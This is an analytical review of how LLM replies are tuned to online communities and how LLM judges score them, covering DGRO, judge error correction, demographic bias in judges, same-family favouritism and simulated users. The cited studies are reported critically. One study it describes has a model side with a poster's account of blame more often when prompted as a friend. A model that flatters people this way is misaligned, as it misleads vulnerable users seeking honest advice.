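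People outside a forum may prefer different replies from those its members upvote. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025; a different team from ComPO's) asked 161 teachers, coaches, counsellors and others in similar jobs to rank replies to 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a self-discipline forum, without telling them who wrote each reply. The raters ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted human replies, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. The posts excluded crises, and the raters predicted benefits rather than observing them. Still, these raters might have ranked a model lower if its replies had been closer to the top-voted ones.

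A model that misses the comments a community values, as models often did in *VASTU*, can therefore still be helpful, and in eating disorder forums a popular norm can itself be dangerous. For the woman whose husband timed her shopping, a model could draw on what the forum's members know without repeating their verdict. It could tell her that the behaviour she describes is controlling, that she is free to leave, and that she should plan how to leave safely before she confronts him.

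## DGRO in eating disorder and conflict forums

Support forums for people with eating disorders have norms that general chatbots often miss, but asking members for their preferences raises ethical problems. Rating replies about their own illness could distress them, and outsiders might misjudge what is appropriate there. Density-guided response optimization (DGRO), which Gerard and Volkova released in March 2026, instead trains a model on what a community already accepts. It needs no preference labels, only a large archive of replies that drew some sign of acceptance, such as upvotes, reposts or further discussion.

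DGRO is based on the assumption that the replies a community accepts in similar situations resemble one another. A new reply that resembles many of them should therefore fit in too.

### How DGRO scores a reply

A sentence encoder, a language model built for comparing texts, first converts every accepted reply in the archive and its context (the post or conversation it answered) into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. Embeddings can be pictured as points in space, with texts of similar meaning close together.

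For a new post, DGRO finds the 150 most similar contexts in the archive and collects the accepted replies to them. It then scores a candidate reply by how densely these replies surround it. If x is the candidate's embedding, xⱼ is the embedding of the j-th accepted reply, and ‖x − xⱼ‖ is the distance between them, the score is

log [ (1/150) × Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / (2σ²)) ].

The exponential term, called a kernel, measures closeness. It is 1 if the accepted reply and the candidate have the same embedding, and falls towards 0 as the distance between their embeddings grows. The constant σ, which depends on the median distance between replies, sets how quickly closeness falls. An accepted reply at distance σ from the candidate has a closeness of 0.61, and one at twice that distance has a closeness of 0.14. DGRO averages the 150 closeness values and takes the logarithm of the average.

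Suppose candidate A is at distance σ from 100 of the accepted replies and 2σ from the other 50, while candidate B is at distance σ from 50 and 2σ from 100. The averages are 0.45 for A and 0.29 for B, so DGRO treats A as the preferred reply. It trains the model on many such pairs with direct preference optimization, as ComPO did with pairs based on votes.

This score rewards typical replies. A helpful reply unlike anything members have written would score low, and when all the candidates are unlike the accepted replies, their ranking is close to arbitrary. In an example from Gerard and Volkova, a post defended buying a weight-loss drug from compounding pharmacies, and DGRO preferred a reply that gave a general definition of the keto diet over one that asked about the drug shortage. Discarding pairs in which both candidates score very low might prevent such mistakes.

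### Predicting votes in seven subreddits

Before using DGRO where no labels exist, Gerard and Volkova tested its scores on the Stanford dataset, in which votes show which of two comments readers preferred. They counted how often readers preferred the comment with the higher density. For comparison, they measured density among 1,000 random replies from the same subreddit, ignoring context, and ran a reward model that the Stanford group had trained on votes.

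| Subreddit | Test pairs | Density, random replies | Density, similar contexts | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 164 | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| r/askhr | 395 | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 1,987 | 49% | 65% | 72% |
| r/asksocialscience | 188 | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| r/changemyview | 1,836 | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| r/askbaking | 1,544 | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 2,563 | 51% | 57% | 72% |

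With similar contexts, density picked the preferred comment 57 to 72% of the time, compared with 65 to 80% for the reward model. Density came within 2 points of the reward model in r/askhistorians but trailed it by 15 in r/askculinary. Results for the smaller subreddits could vary a lot by chance. The paper gives a margin of error of 1 point for r/asksocialscience, but the usual formula gives about 7 points for its 188 pairs.

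Restricting the comparison to similar contexts helped in every subreddit, which supports the idea that what a community accepts depends on the situation. Gerard and Volkova also argue that finding similar posts is not enough without measuring density, because a method that copied the majority label of the 150 most similar posts scored only 49 to 58%. But that method had almost no chance of succeeding, because the label in the Stanford dataset records only whether the preferred comment is listed first or second, and the order is random.

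The experiment also did not test whether DGRO can distinguish accepted comments from rejected ones, because the archive contained both preferred and less preferred comments, all with at least one upvote. High density therefore means that a comment is typical of upvoted replies to similar posts. Such comments may be preferred because they fit the community's norms, or simply because they answer the question. Comparing density with simple rules, such as choosing the longer comment, would help separate these explanations, but the paper includes no such comparison.

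Density was more accurate where voters agreed more. Gerard and Volkova measured agreement by the ratio of the two comments' scores, so 60 points against 10 is a clearer preference than 12 against 10. They grouped the pairs by this ratio and found a rank correlation between agreement and accuracy of 0.48 across all subreddits and 0.26 to 0.90 within individual subreddits. They describe five of the seven correlations as statistically significant, but their table shows only four. The p-values imply that each correlation was calculated from just eight to ten groups of pairs.

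They take this pattern as evidence that density captures a community's judgment rather than a fixed bias of the method. But a fixed bias could produce the same pattern. If voters and density both favoured longer comments, density would be most accurate on the pairs with the most lopsided votes.

The Stanford group had already noted that strong preferences are easier to predict than weak ones, and recommended reporting accuracy at each score ratio instead of a single figure. This matters when comparing communities, because a forum where most scores are nearly tied will look harder to predict, as will one with few voters.

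The density scores also worked as training labels. Models trained on them achieved much of the accuracy of models trained on real votes, and switching to any of four other base models changed the result by at most 0.6 points.

### Win rates in four communities

Gerard and Volkova then applied DGRO to eating disorder communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, and to groups on VK, a Russian-language social network, that were documenting a conflict. The archives ranged from about 43,000 posts on Twitter to 9.2 million on Reddit. Clinical experts helped prepare the eating disorder data.

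They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model from 2023, and compared it with a base model without adaptation, a model given example replies in its prompt, and a model with ordinary fine-tuning on the community's text. GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies on relevance and on authenticity, meaning whether a reply sounded like the community. Each judged every comparison three times, with the answers in random order.

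| Community | DGRO over base model | Over prompting with examples | Over ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict, VK | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

DGRO won 72 to 81% of comparisons with the base model but only 54 to 58% of those with ordinary fine-tuning. From these rates, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that fine-tuning alone would beat the base model 66 to 77% of the time. Most of DGRO's advantage over the base model therefore probably comes from training on the community's text, and the density scores add a little more.

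The paper gives DGRO's win rate over fine-tuning on Reddit as 58.8% in the text but 53.8% in the table, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The text also reports a p-value below 0.001, which fits 58.8%. With the table's margin of 3.1 points, a win rate of 53.8% would have a p-value of about 0.02. Reddit would be DGRO's best result against fine-tuning at 58.8% and its worst at 53.8%.

The paper also describes the judging in two ways. According to the methods section, judges compared a model's reply with a real reply from the community. According to the caption of the results table, they compared two models' replies, with the real one as context. If the methods section is correct, a win rate between two models would have to come from an indirect calculation that the paper does not explain. If the caption is correct, the judges did a different task from the experts who checked their reliability,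 who compared model replies with real ones.

### The expert check

For this check, three experts per community rated 50 examples from that community, 200 in all. The paper calls them domain experts but does not say whether any belonged to the communities.

| Community | Agreement among experts (alpha) | Judges matched expert majority |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 0.46 | 77.9% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 0.42 | 74.6% |
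| Eating disorders, Twitter | 0.44 | 79.1% |
| Conflict, VK | 0.51 | 82.0% |

Gerard and Volkova conclude that the judges together are as reliable as one more expert, which is plausible. If the experts chose each of two options about equally often and made independent errors, an alpha of 0.46 would mean that a fourth expert matched the majority of the other three about 79% of the time. The judges matched the experts' majority 78.4% of the time overall.

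The differences between communities are less certain. If each of the 50 examples counts once, every percentage in the table has a margin of error of 11 or 12 points, so the judges may be equally accurate in all four communities.

### What judge errors do to a win rate

Even a judge as reliable as an expert can distort a win rate. Let w be DGRO's true win rate, the share of comparisons it deserves to win, and let a be the judge's accuracy. The judge awards DGRO a win either by correctly recognising a deserved one or by getting a deserved loss wrong, so the observed win rate is

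a × w + (1 − a) × (1 − w).

A true win rate of 60% appears as 55% if the judge's accuracy is 0.75 and as 58% if it is 0.90. Like position bias, these errors pull every win rate towards 50%. Collecting more judgments makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the distortion.

If a judge is more accurate in one community than in another, DGRO's measured win rates can differ even when its true win rates are the same. With a true win rate of 60% in both communities and judge accuracies of 0.90 and 0.75, the measured rates will be 58% and 55%. The difference in accuracy can also hide a real gap. If the true rates are 60% and 66%, both measured rates will be 58%.

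The results for DGRO may contain a false gap. Its win rates over the base model rank the four communities in exactly the same order as the judges' agreement with the experts, with the forums lowest and VK highest. To see how much judge errors could matter, one can solve the formula for the true win rate,

w = (observed rate − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1),

and use the judges' agreement with the expert majority as a.

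| Community | Over base model, observed | Corrected | Over fine-tuning, observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75% | 96% | 54% | 57% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72% | 95% | 58% | 65% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76% | 95% | 57% | 62% |
| Conflict, VK | 81% | 98% | 55% | 58% |

The spread between communities shrinks from 8.5 points to about 3 against the base model, but grows from about 4 to 9 against fine-tuning. These corrections are only illustrations, because nobody knows the judges' accuracy well enough to make better estimates. If it were 85% in the forums, DGRO's true win rate over the base model would be 82%, but at 65% the formula would give an impossible 124%. Accuracy may also depend on the models being compared, since a judge can more easily recognise the better reply when the two replies are very different.

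The formula also assumes symmetric errors, so the judge is as likely to miss a deserved win for DGRO as for its opponent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version with a separate accuracy for each side. Suppose a judge recognises 80% of DGRO's deserved wins but only 70% of the fine-tuned model's. If the two models are equally good, DGRO will appear to win 55% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3). A modest asymmetry could therefore produce a lead about as large as DGRO's over fine-tuning, even though symmetric errors cannot turn a tie into a lead.

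LLM judges make lopsided errors. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini overestimated how often people preferred Claude 4 Opus. For another model, Qwen3-235B, the confidence intervals around the raw win rates never contained the true value with either judge tested. Accuracy can also vary by subject. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found that a judge generally agreed with experts less in dietetics than in mental health, and eating disorder forums involve both.

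Lee and colleagues correct for such errors by having people label a sample of comparisons, then using the labels to measure the judge's accuracy for each side and adjust the win rate. Researchers need to do this separately for each system they compare. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used one set of error rates to correct a judge's scores for two models on biology questions. The judge was much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other, and the correction put the wrong model ahead.

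The correction also takes many labels. In one example from Lee and colleagues, it took about 200 to narrow the result to a range of 10 points. On data from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than a win rate based on the human labels alone. Gerard and Volkova could have reported such a win rate from their 200 expert-rated examples. They write that experts preferred DGRO's replies, but give figures only for how well the judges matched the experts.

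### Acceptance, consent and safety

Gerard and Volkova's warning that acceptance is not endorsement matters especially in eating disorder communities. Members who have left do not shape the data, although their views would be particularly useful because some may have recovered and the group may have harmed others. The signals are also ambiguous, since the archive counts Twitter replies and retweets as acceptance, but people also reply to object.

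The platform also affects what survives in an archive. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter, Reddit and TikTok. On all three, people vented and received emotional support in similar ways. But content that glorified the illness was widespread on Twitter, which moderated it least, and circulated in closely knit groups with few links to others. Reddit had banned forums devoted to such content in 2018, and its discussions focused more on recovery. A model trained on the Twitter and Reddit archives would learn different norms from each, partly because of moderation decisions made by the platforms rather than their members.

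The same group can both support and harm people, so removing the worst forums does not solve the problem. *The complexities and contradictions of online eating disorder content*, a review of 13 studies of young people with eating difficulties, found that online communities offered belonging and refuge from stigma but also created new difficulties.

People can also like a reply without noticing what is wrong with it. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. The model agreed with the poster's account of what had happened and who was to blame more often when told to answer as a close friend, and less often when told to answer as a therapist. Lay raters found the two styles about equally helpful, and they noticed only 60% of the cases of such agreement that two clinically trained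 raters had both identified. Forum members who upvote a comforting reply may also overlook this kind of agreement.

DGRO's evaluation could not detect this kind of harm, because the judges assessed only relevance and authenticity. A reply that reinforced someone's illness could score well on both if it sounded like the forum. Asking the same judges about safety might not be enough. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a test of clinical nutrition advice, one LLM judge agreed with experts on factual accuracy and completeness almost as closely as the experts agreed with one another. On safety, both judges tested agreed poorly with the experts and gave much higher ratings than the experts did.

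Experts disagree about safety as well. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to mental health questions, including some about eating disorders. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a reliability scale where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The disagreements were systematic. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 for how clearly they stated the AI's limits, because few included a reminder that the reply came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough to suggest professional help. A majority vote would hide this difference in standards.

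Members who post in public have also not agreed to let a model imitate them or join their discussions. In r/changemyview, one of the seven subreddits in DGRO's first test, University of Zurich researchers posted 1,783 comments from AI accounts without authorisation over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator objected that some accounts had falsely claimed to be a Black man or a survivor of sexual assault. The moderators contrasted this with OpenAI's persuasion tests, which used a downloaded copy of the forum's data and did not experiment on members without their consent. DGRO's experiments also used archived posts, but a model trained to sound like a member could make covert participation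 easier.

Gerard and Volkova recommend the method only for stable communities with established norms, enough data and values that suit the intended purpose. They advise against using it across a whole platform, because doing so could entrench dominant norms and because organised groups could manipulate the votes it learns from. They consider it a tool for analysis, not deployment, unless there is community consent, governance and a way for people to seek redress. For mental health forums, they also call for consulting the people affected before any deployment.

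They add that direct human supervision is still needed in communities that are small, polarised, changing quickly or governed by harmful norms. That probably rules out using DGRO without such supervision in some of the communities they tested, such as eating disorder groups on Twitter and conflict groups on VK. Preference labels are also hardest to collect in these kinds of communities, which is why they developed DGRO.

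## Whose judgments an LLM judge reproduces

The experts who checked DGRO's judges settled each example by majority vote, and the judges matched that vote about as often as another expert would have. This check can't show whether a judge agrees with some kinds of people more than others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) looked for this by comparing 23 open models with 971 people who had stated their gender, age, race and education. These people had rated workplace emails for politeness, tweets for intimacy and Reddit comments for offensiveness. Each of the 7,210 texts had about six ratings.

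Nobody in this study chose between two answers, so it provides only indirect evidence about win rates. But an LLM judge that compares replies for tone probably uses the same standards for what is rude or too personal.

### Equal averages, different opinions

In one Reddit comment, the writer used swear words and hoped that courts would strike down laws about what women can do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive the comment was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very).

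| Raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Women | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |

The men all gave middling ratings, while the women's ratings ranged from one end of the scale to the other. A judge that predicted 2.5 would still seem equally accurate for both groups.

Earth mover's distance captures this difference. It treats each group's ratings as piles of earth on five spots, one step apart, and measures the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other. To turn the men's ratings into the women's, two ratings move from 2 to 1 and one moves from 3 to 5. That makes four steps for four people, so the distance is 1. If P₁ is the share of one group's ratings at 1, P₂ the share at 2 or below, and so on, and Q₁ to Q₄ are the same for the other group, then

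EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|.

Here the distance is 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1. The largest possible distance is 4, when everyone in one group answers 1 and everyone in the other answers 5. Occhipinti and colleagues turn the distance into a similarity score, 1 − EMD/4, which is 0.75 for these men and women.

Each model's ratings come from the probabilities it gave to the five answers. For this comment, Llama 70B gave a 52% probability to a rating of 4 and 40% to a rating of 3. Its similarity score is 0.76 with the men and 0.64 with the women.

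### The judge's default

When the prompt contained only the text and the question, the models matched White annotators better than Black annotators. The average gap in similarity was 0.089 for base models, which are trained only to continue text, and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. These gaps are equivalent to moving 36% and 19% of the ratings by one step, respectively.

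The larger of these gaps is mostly an artefact. Suppose half of a group would rate a comment 2 and the other half 3, and a model predicts exactly that. The model scores 1 when compared with a large sample of the group, but only 0.875 when compared with a single rater, who has to pick 2 or 3. Many texts had just one Black or Asian rater, so a model that spreads its probability across ratings, as base models do, loses points on those groups even when its prediction is right.

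Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this by keeping one random rating per group for each text. The base models' gaps shrank a lot, and a few reversed. The tuned models' gaps also shrank, but every tuned model still matched White annotators best. The researchers also compared only each model's most likely answer with each group's most common one. In that comparison, the base models' gaps largely closed, while most of the tuned models' racial gaps grew. The tuned models' lean toward White annotators is therefore well supported, but its size is uncertain.

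How closely models match each group also varies by task. On offensiveness, the average White-Black gap for tuned models was only 0.023, and three of the 12 did not match White annotators better than Black ones. All the models were closest to college-educated annotators when the three tasks were combined, but on offensiveness nine of the 12 tuned models were closest to people with a high school education or less. The models matched men and women about equally well. Most tuned models were closest to the youngest annotators, while base models were generally closest to the oldest.

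*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), an earlier test of GPT-4o and Claude, also found differences by race and age. The models' offensiveness ratings were 0.01 points further from a rater's for each additional year of the rater's age, or 0.4 points further for a 65-year-old than for a 25-year-old.

A gap like this can have causes other than a model sharing one group's outlook. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) considers several, including that some texts are harder to rate, some annotators are more sensitive, and some groups agree less among themselves. Any judge would match a group less well if its members disagreed more with each other. The groups in Occhipinti and colleagues' data may also have rated different mixes of easy and hard texts, because each text had only six ratings and some texts probably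 had no Black or Asian rater.

### Telling the judge to answer as a group

Researchers often try to correct a judge's lean towards some groups' judgments by describing a person in the prompt. Occhipinti and colleagues added lines such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White" and measured whether the model's ratings moved closer to those of the named group. Ten of the 11 base models improved. Of the 12 tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse, and their average change was close to zero.

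That average combines opposite effects. When told to answer as members of each group, tuned models matched White annotators and men better than they did with no instructions, but matched Black annotators, Asian annotators and women less well. The largest loss for a single trait was 0.033, for Black annotators.

Most of the drop in similarity came from the offensiveness task, where it fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and by 0.035 each for Asian annotators and women. On intimacy, similarity fell clearly only for Black annotators (by 0.018), and on politeness it did not fall clearly for any of these groups. Describing two traits still lowered similarity across all tasks, by 0.019 for Black men and 0.036 for Black women. On offensiveness, it fell by 0.087 for Black women, the largest effect in the study.

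The paper summarises this as helping majority groups and harming minority groups, and it counts women as a minority group because of known biases in language models. The summary fits the results for race and gender better than those for education, where a high school profile helped and a graduate degree profile hurt. The harm is also more robust than the help. When the researchers reworded the prompt as an interview in which the model states its own traits, the effect on tuned models became negative for all 16 groups, including White annotators and men.

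To see how the profiles affected the tuned models, the researchers compared the shift in the models' ratings with the actual difference between the group's average rating and the overall average. The table uses a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Offensiveness, real difference | Offensiveness, shift in models | Politeness, real difference | Politeness, shift in models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
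| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |
| Black women | +0.061 | +0.104 | +0.016 | −0.011 |

Occhipinti and colleagues found that women rated comments about as offensive as everyone else did, but models told to answer as women rated them as more offensive. Black annotators' ratings did differ from others', and the models exaggerated that difference by about half. The researchers conclude that giving a model a demographic profile triggers a stereotype.

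Exaggeration alone can't explain the loss for Black annotators, though. A model that started at the average human rating would have been 0.052 too low for them before the shift and 0.028 too high afterwards, so the shift would have reduced its error. The tuned models probably rated the comments as too offensive to begin with, or the profile distorted the spread of their ratings.

The politeness results also depend heavily on how the models rate emails without a profile. Those ratings averaged 0.38, compared with 0.58 for people. Most profiles raised the ratings and so improved the match, but fewer than half moved them in the direction in which the group actually differed. A better test would first correct each model's overall rating level and then measure what the profile adds.

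Tuning is a plausible source of the uneven effects, since profiles helped the base models with every group. But the base models also had more room to improve. Before profiles were added, the tuned models were 0.077 closer to the annotators, and profiles improved the base models by only 0.014 on average. Larger models matched people better overall, but profiles didn't help them more than they helped smaller models.

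Adding more detail to the profile does not solve the problem either. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the traits recorded in five datasets on five small open models. Agreement with human raters usually peaked with one to three traits and fell when the prompt included all of them. Part of this pattern comes from comparing only the best result for each number of traits, because eight traits allow 56 combinations of three but only one of all eight. However, chance alone would favour four traits, which allow 70 combinations, over one to three. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile.

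Naming a subreddit in a judge's prompt could evoke a stereotype in the same way, but researchers can't run this test on Reddit without individual votes.

### Swapping the discussions

*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's scores depend on the community at all, using questions posted to r/AskReddit in September 2025. Five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered the questions in under 50 words, and three larger models scored the answers to 1,000 of them for relevance and faithfulness, each on a scale from 1 to 5. For relevance, each judge was given only the question and the answer. For faithfulness, it was also given up to 50 of the real replies and rated how well the answer reflected the views in them.

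The researchers then shuffled the answers among the questions and had the judges score them again. An answer recommending strawberry Pop-Tarts might now appear in a thread about the least stressful job. Shuffling does not change an answer's length or fluency, so a judge that rewards good writing regardless of the discussion would give the answers the same scores as before.

| Judge | Relevance, real | Relevance, swapped | Faithfulness, real | Faithfulness, swapped |
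|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 4.36 | 1.21 | 3.20 | 1.11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.59 | 1.21 | 3.18 | 1.17 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 4.07 | 1.20 | 2.85 | 1.18 |

All three judges passed easily, but the test is easy because a judge can pass by recognizing a thread's topic, without knowing what the community's members think. The judges rated relevance without seeing the community's replies, yet those ratings separated real from swapped answers even more sharply than the faithfulness ratings did.

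A harder version of the test would use the same question for different communities. For example, a researcher could have the judge score one casual answer about the fall of Rome against replies from r/History, then against replies from r/AskHistorians. If the score stayed the same, the judge would be responding only to the topic.

Krishnappa and colleagues also asked whether the scores could be used to distinguish the five models. For both questions, they used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one. They evaluated automatic measures of text similarity in the same way, including cosine similarity, which compares the embeddings of whole texts, and BERTScore precision, which compares each word of the answer with the closest match in the human reply.

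| Measure | Real against swapped | Largest gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, relevance | 3.2 to 3.5 | 0.40 to 0.57 |
| Judges, faithfulness | 2.0 to 2.4 | 0.10 to 0.16 |
| Cosine similarity | about 2 | under 0.1 |
| BERTScore precision | about 0.8 | up to 0.63 |

The paper concludes from the automatic measures that validity, meaning the ability to tell real from swapped answers, trades off against the ability to tell models apart. Cosine similarity was strong on validity but useless for telling models apart, while BERTScore was the reverse.

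Length accounts for much of this tradeoff. The models' average answers ranged from 12 to 33 words, and BERTScore ranked the models almost exactly from shortest to longest. After a correction for length, the largest gap between models on this measure fell from 0.63 to 0.09, so it could no longer distinguish them either. The judges' relevance scores also followed length, but favoured longer answers. MoverScore, an automatic measure that applies earth mover's distance to word embeddings, kept a gap of 0.34 after the correction, but it was much worse than cosine similarity at detecting swapped answers.

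The small gaps in faithfulness may mean that the judges miss real differences, or that five models of similar size reflect the community about equally well. Adding a model known to be much better or worse would help decide between these explanations. Either way, passing the swap test does not show that a judge can rank models. The judges' high agreement (an alpha of 0.85 to 0.90) offers little reassurance, because half the items were swapped answers that nearly always scored about 1.

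### Judges from the same family

A judge can also favor answers from certain models. In a study where no judge scored its own answers, Awuni and colleagues found an average lift of 6.7 points for answers from a judge's own model family. They also reported the lift for each family.

| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges |
|---|---|---|
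| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |

Judges gave their own family's answers more support than other judges did, by 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing different judges on the same family's answers removes the effect of differences in quality between families. Every judge tended to rate Qwen's answers high and Yi's low, so comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other families would have been misleading. By that measure, the Qwen judge favoured its own family by 16 points and the Yi judge showed no favouritism.

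LLM judges may favor answers from their own model family partly because the wording is familiar. The words in these answers were about twice as predictable to the judge as those in other answers. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, although the design can't show that predictability causes the preference. Controlling for human verdicts on the same answers did not reduce the effect, so better quality probably doesn't explain it.

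The choice of judges affected many individual results. A panel in which one judge shared a family with a contestant changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel of all four families. Favouritism may not explain all of these changes, since judges differ in other ways. A Gemma-only panel changed 58.3% of outcomes, mainly because Gemma so often picked whichever answer came first.

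If an LLM judge raises a model's win rate by the same amount in every community, the gaps between communities stay the same, but the model may appear to win where it should lose. For example, a 7-point lift would turn true win rates of 48% in one forum and 58% in another into 55% and 65%. A lift that varied between forums would create a false difference between them, as position bias can.

Balanced panels reduce family preference but not errors that all the judges share. In Kohli's test of nine judges, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. A panel drawn from Occhipinti and colleagues' tuned models would have the same problem, because nearly all of those models lean towards the same annotators.

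### When averages are enough

Many evaluations only need to find which model people prefer overall. If a judge's errors are random, they cancel over thousands of comparisons, and it may not matter that the judge is often wrong about what a particular person prefers.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this view in *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier, and had each of them talk to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. One was the standard model, one had a description of the person in its prompt, and two were fine-tuned on the earlier ratings, one using everyone's pooled ratings and the other adapted to each person. GPT-4o then simulated each participant based on their background and stated values. In one condition it ranked the models using the participant's real conversations, and in the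 other it used conversations it had held with the models itself.

The strengths estimated from the simulated rankings correlated almost perfectly with those from the human rankings (0.99 for the real conversations and 0.98 for the simulated ones). Such high correlations are easier to reach with only four models, two of them clearly better liked than the rest. GPT-4o also reversed the human order of the top two when it ranked the real conversations.

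The simulation predicted individuals' preferences poorly. GPT-4o identified a person's favourite model 40% of the time from the real conversations and 32% of the time from its own. People's own numerical ratings and rankings gave the same favourite 69% of the time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The odds reported in the paper imply that always naming the most popular model, without knowing anything about the person, would be right about a third of the time, so GPT-4o did no better than this when using its own conversations.

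The simulated users also favoured safer subjects, such as remote work and universal basic income, while real participants brought up abortion, immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The simulated users flattered the models more and varied much less from one another, most noticeably in conversations about emotional wellbeing. If a model's relative quality depends on the subject, a simulation with the wrong mix of subjects can get even the overall ranking wrong. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues note that researchers have since developed better ways to simulate users.

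Newer judges can still get averages wrong. *DSArena* (2026) compares AI agents that do data science. Three recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, agreed with human votes on 66 to 67% of 500 comparisons, and their rankings of the agents only loosely matched the human ranking. Some of that mismatch may be noise, because 500 comparisons are few for a whole leaderboard. But the judges also shared a bias toward agents that generated more files, and averaging does not cancel errors that consistently favor the same kind of agent. The judges chose the agent with more files 72% of the time, compared with 65% for people.

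Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the best case for using a model to estimate a particular group's average rating in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with ratings from at least 50 members of each group. For women, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. That is useful when recruiting is difficult, but an average of so few ratings is imprecise. If a group is evenly split, the average of four yes-or-no ratings is typically off by 25 percentage points.

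These results are more encouraging than those of Occhipinti and colleagues, perhaps because estimating what share of a group would object is easier for a model than answering as a member of that group. With yes-or-no ratings, the average also determines the whole distribution, so two groups with the same average must have the same spread of opinion.

A judge that tracks averages is therefore enough for choosing one model for a whole population, if a check with people from that population shows that its bias is small compared with the gap between the models. It is not enough for measuring unevenness. Suppose 80% of users prefer model X in 60% of comparisons, and the other 20% prefer it in only 40%. The true overall win rate is 56%. A judge that applies the larger group's preferences to everyone would estimate 60%, only 4 points too high, but it would miss the 20-point difference between the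 groups.

Checking an LLM judge against human raters can miss this problem if the check covers only which answer is better overall. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), a judge agreed with Singaporeans and long-term residents on the better of two answers (weighted kappa 0.57) about as well as they agreed with one another (0.55). The judge agreed with them much less on which answer better fitted its intended persona (0.32).

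Amin and colleagues likewise found that a model's errors grew as the group became narrower, and were generally larger for less common racial groups. Humans did better than most of the models at estimating how men's and non-binary people's views of the same comment differed.

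## HUMAINE and model rankings by age, ethnicity and politics

An LLM judge that reproduces the majority's preferences cannot show where a minority differs, so measuring the difference requires raters from every group. Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid studies, used such raters for a chatbot leaderboard called HUMAINE. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) compared 28 models using the votes of 23,404 people in the UK and the US.

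The researchers recruited participants for 22 groups, or strata. The US and the UK each had three age groups (18–34, 35–54 and 55 or over) and four ethnic groups, and the US had three political groups while the UK had five. One person could count towards several strata, and each stratum had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

Participants picked their own topic and chatted with two unnamed models side by side, sending every message to both. They had to complete at least three turns before voting, and the median conversation had six. Participants then chose the overall winner and said which model did better on each of four qualities: task performance and reasoning, communication style, fluidity of the interaction, and trust, ethics and safety. They could answer "tie" to any of the five questions.

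Sending both models the same messages keeps the two conversations comparable, but a follow-up prompted by one model's answer may make little sense as a reply to the other's. Participants also watched the answers appear as the models wrote them, so a model could lose votes for being slow.

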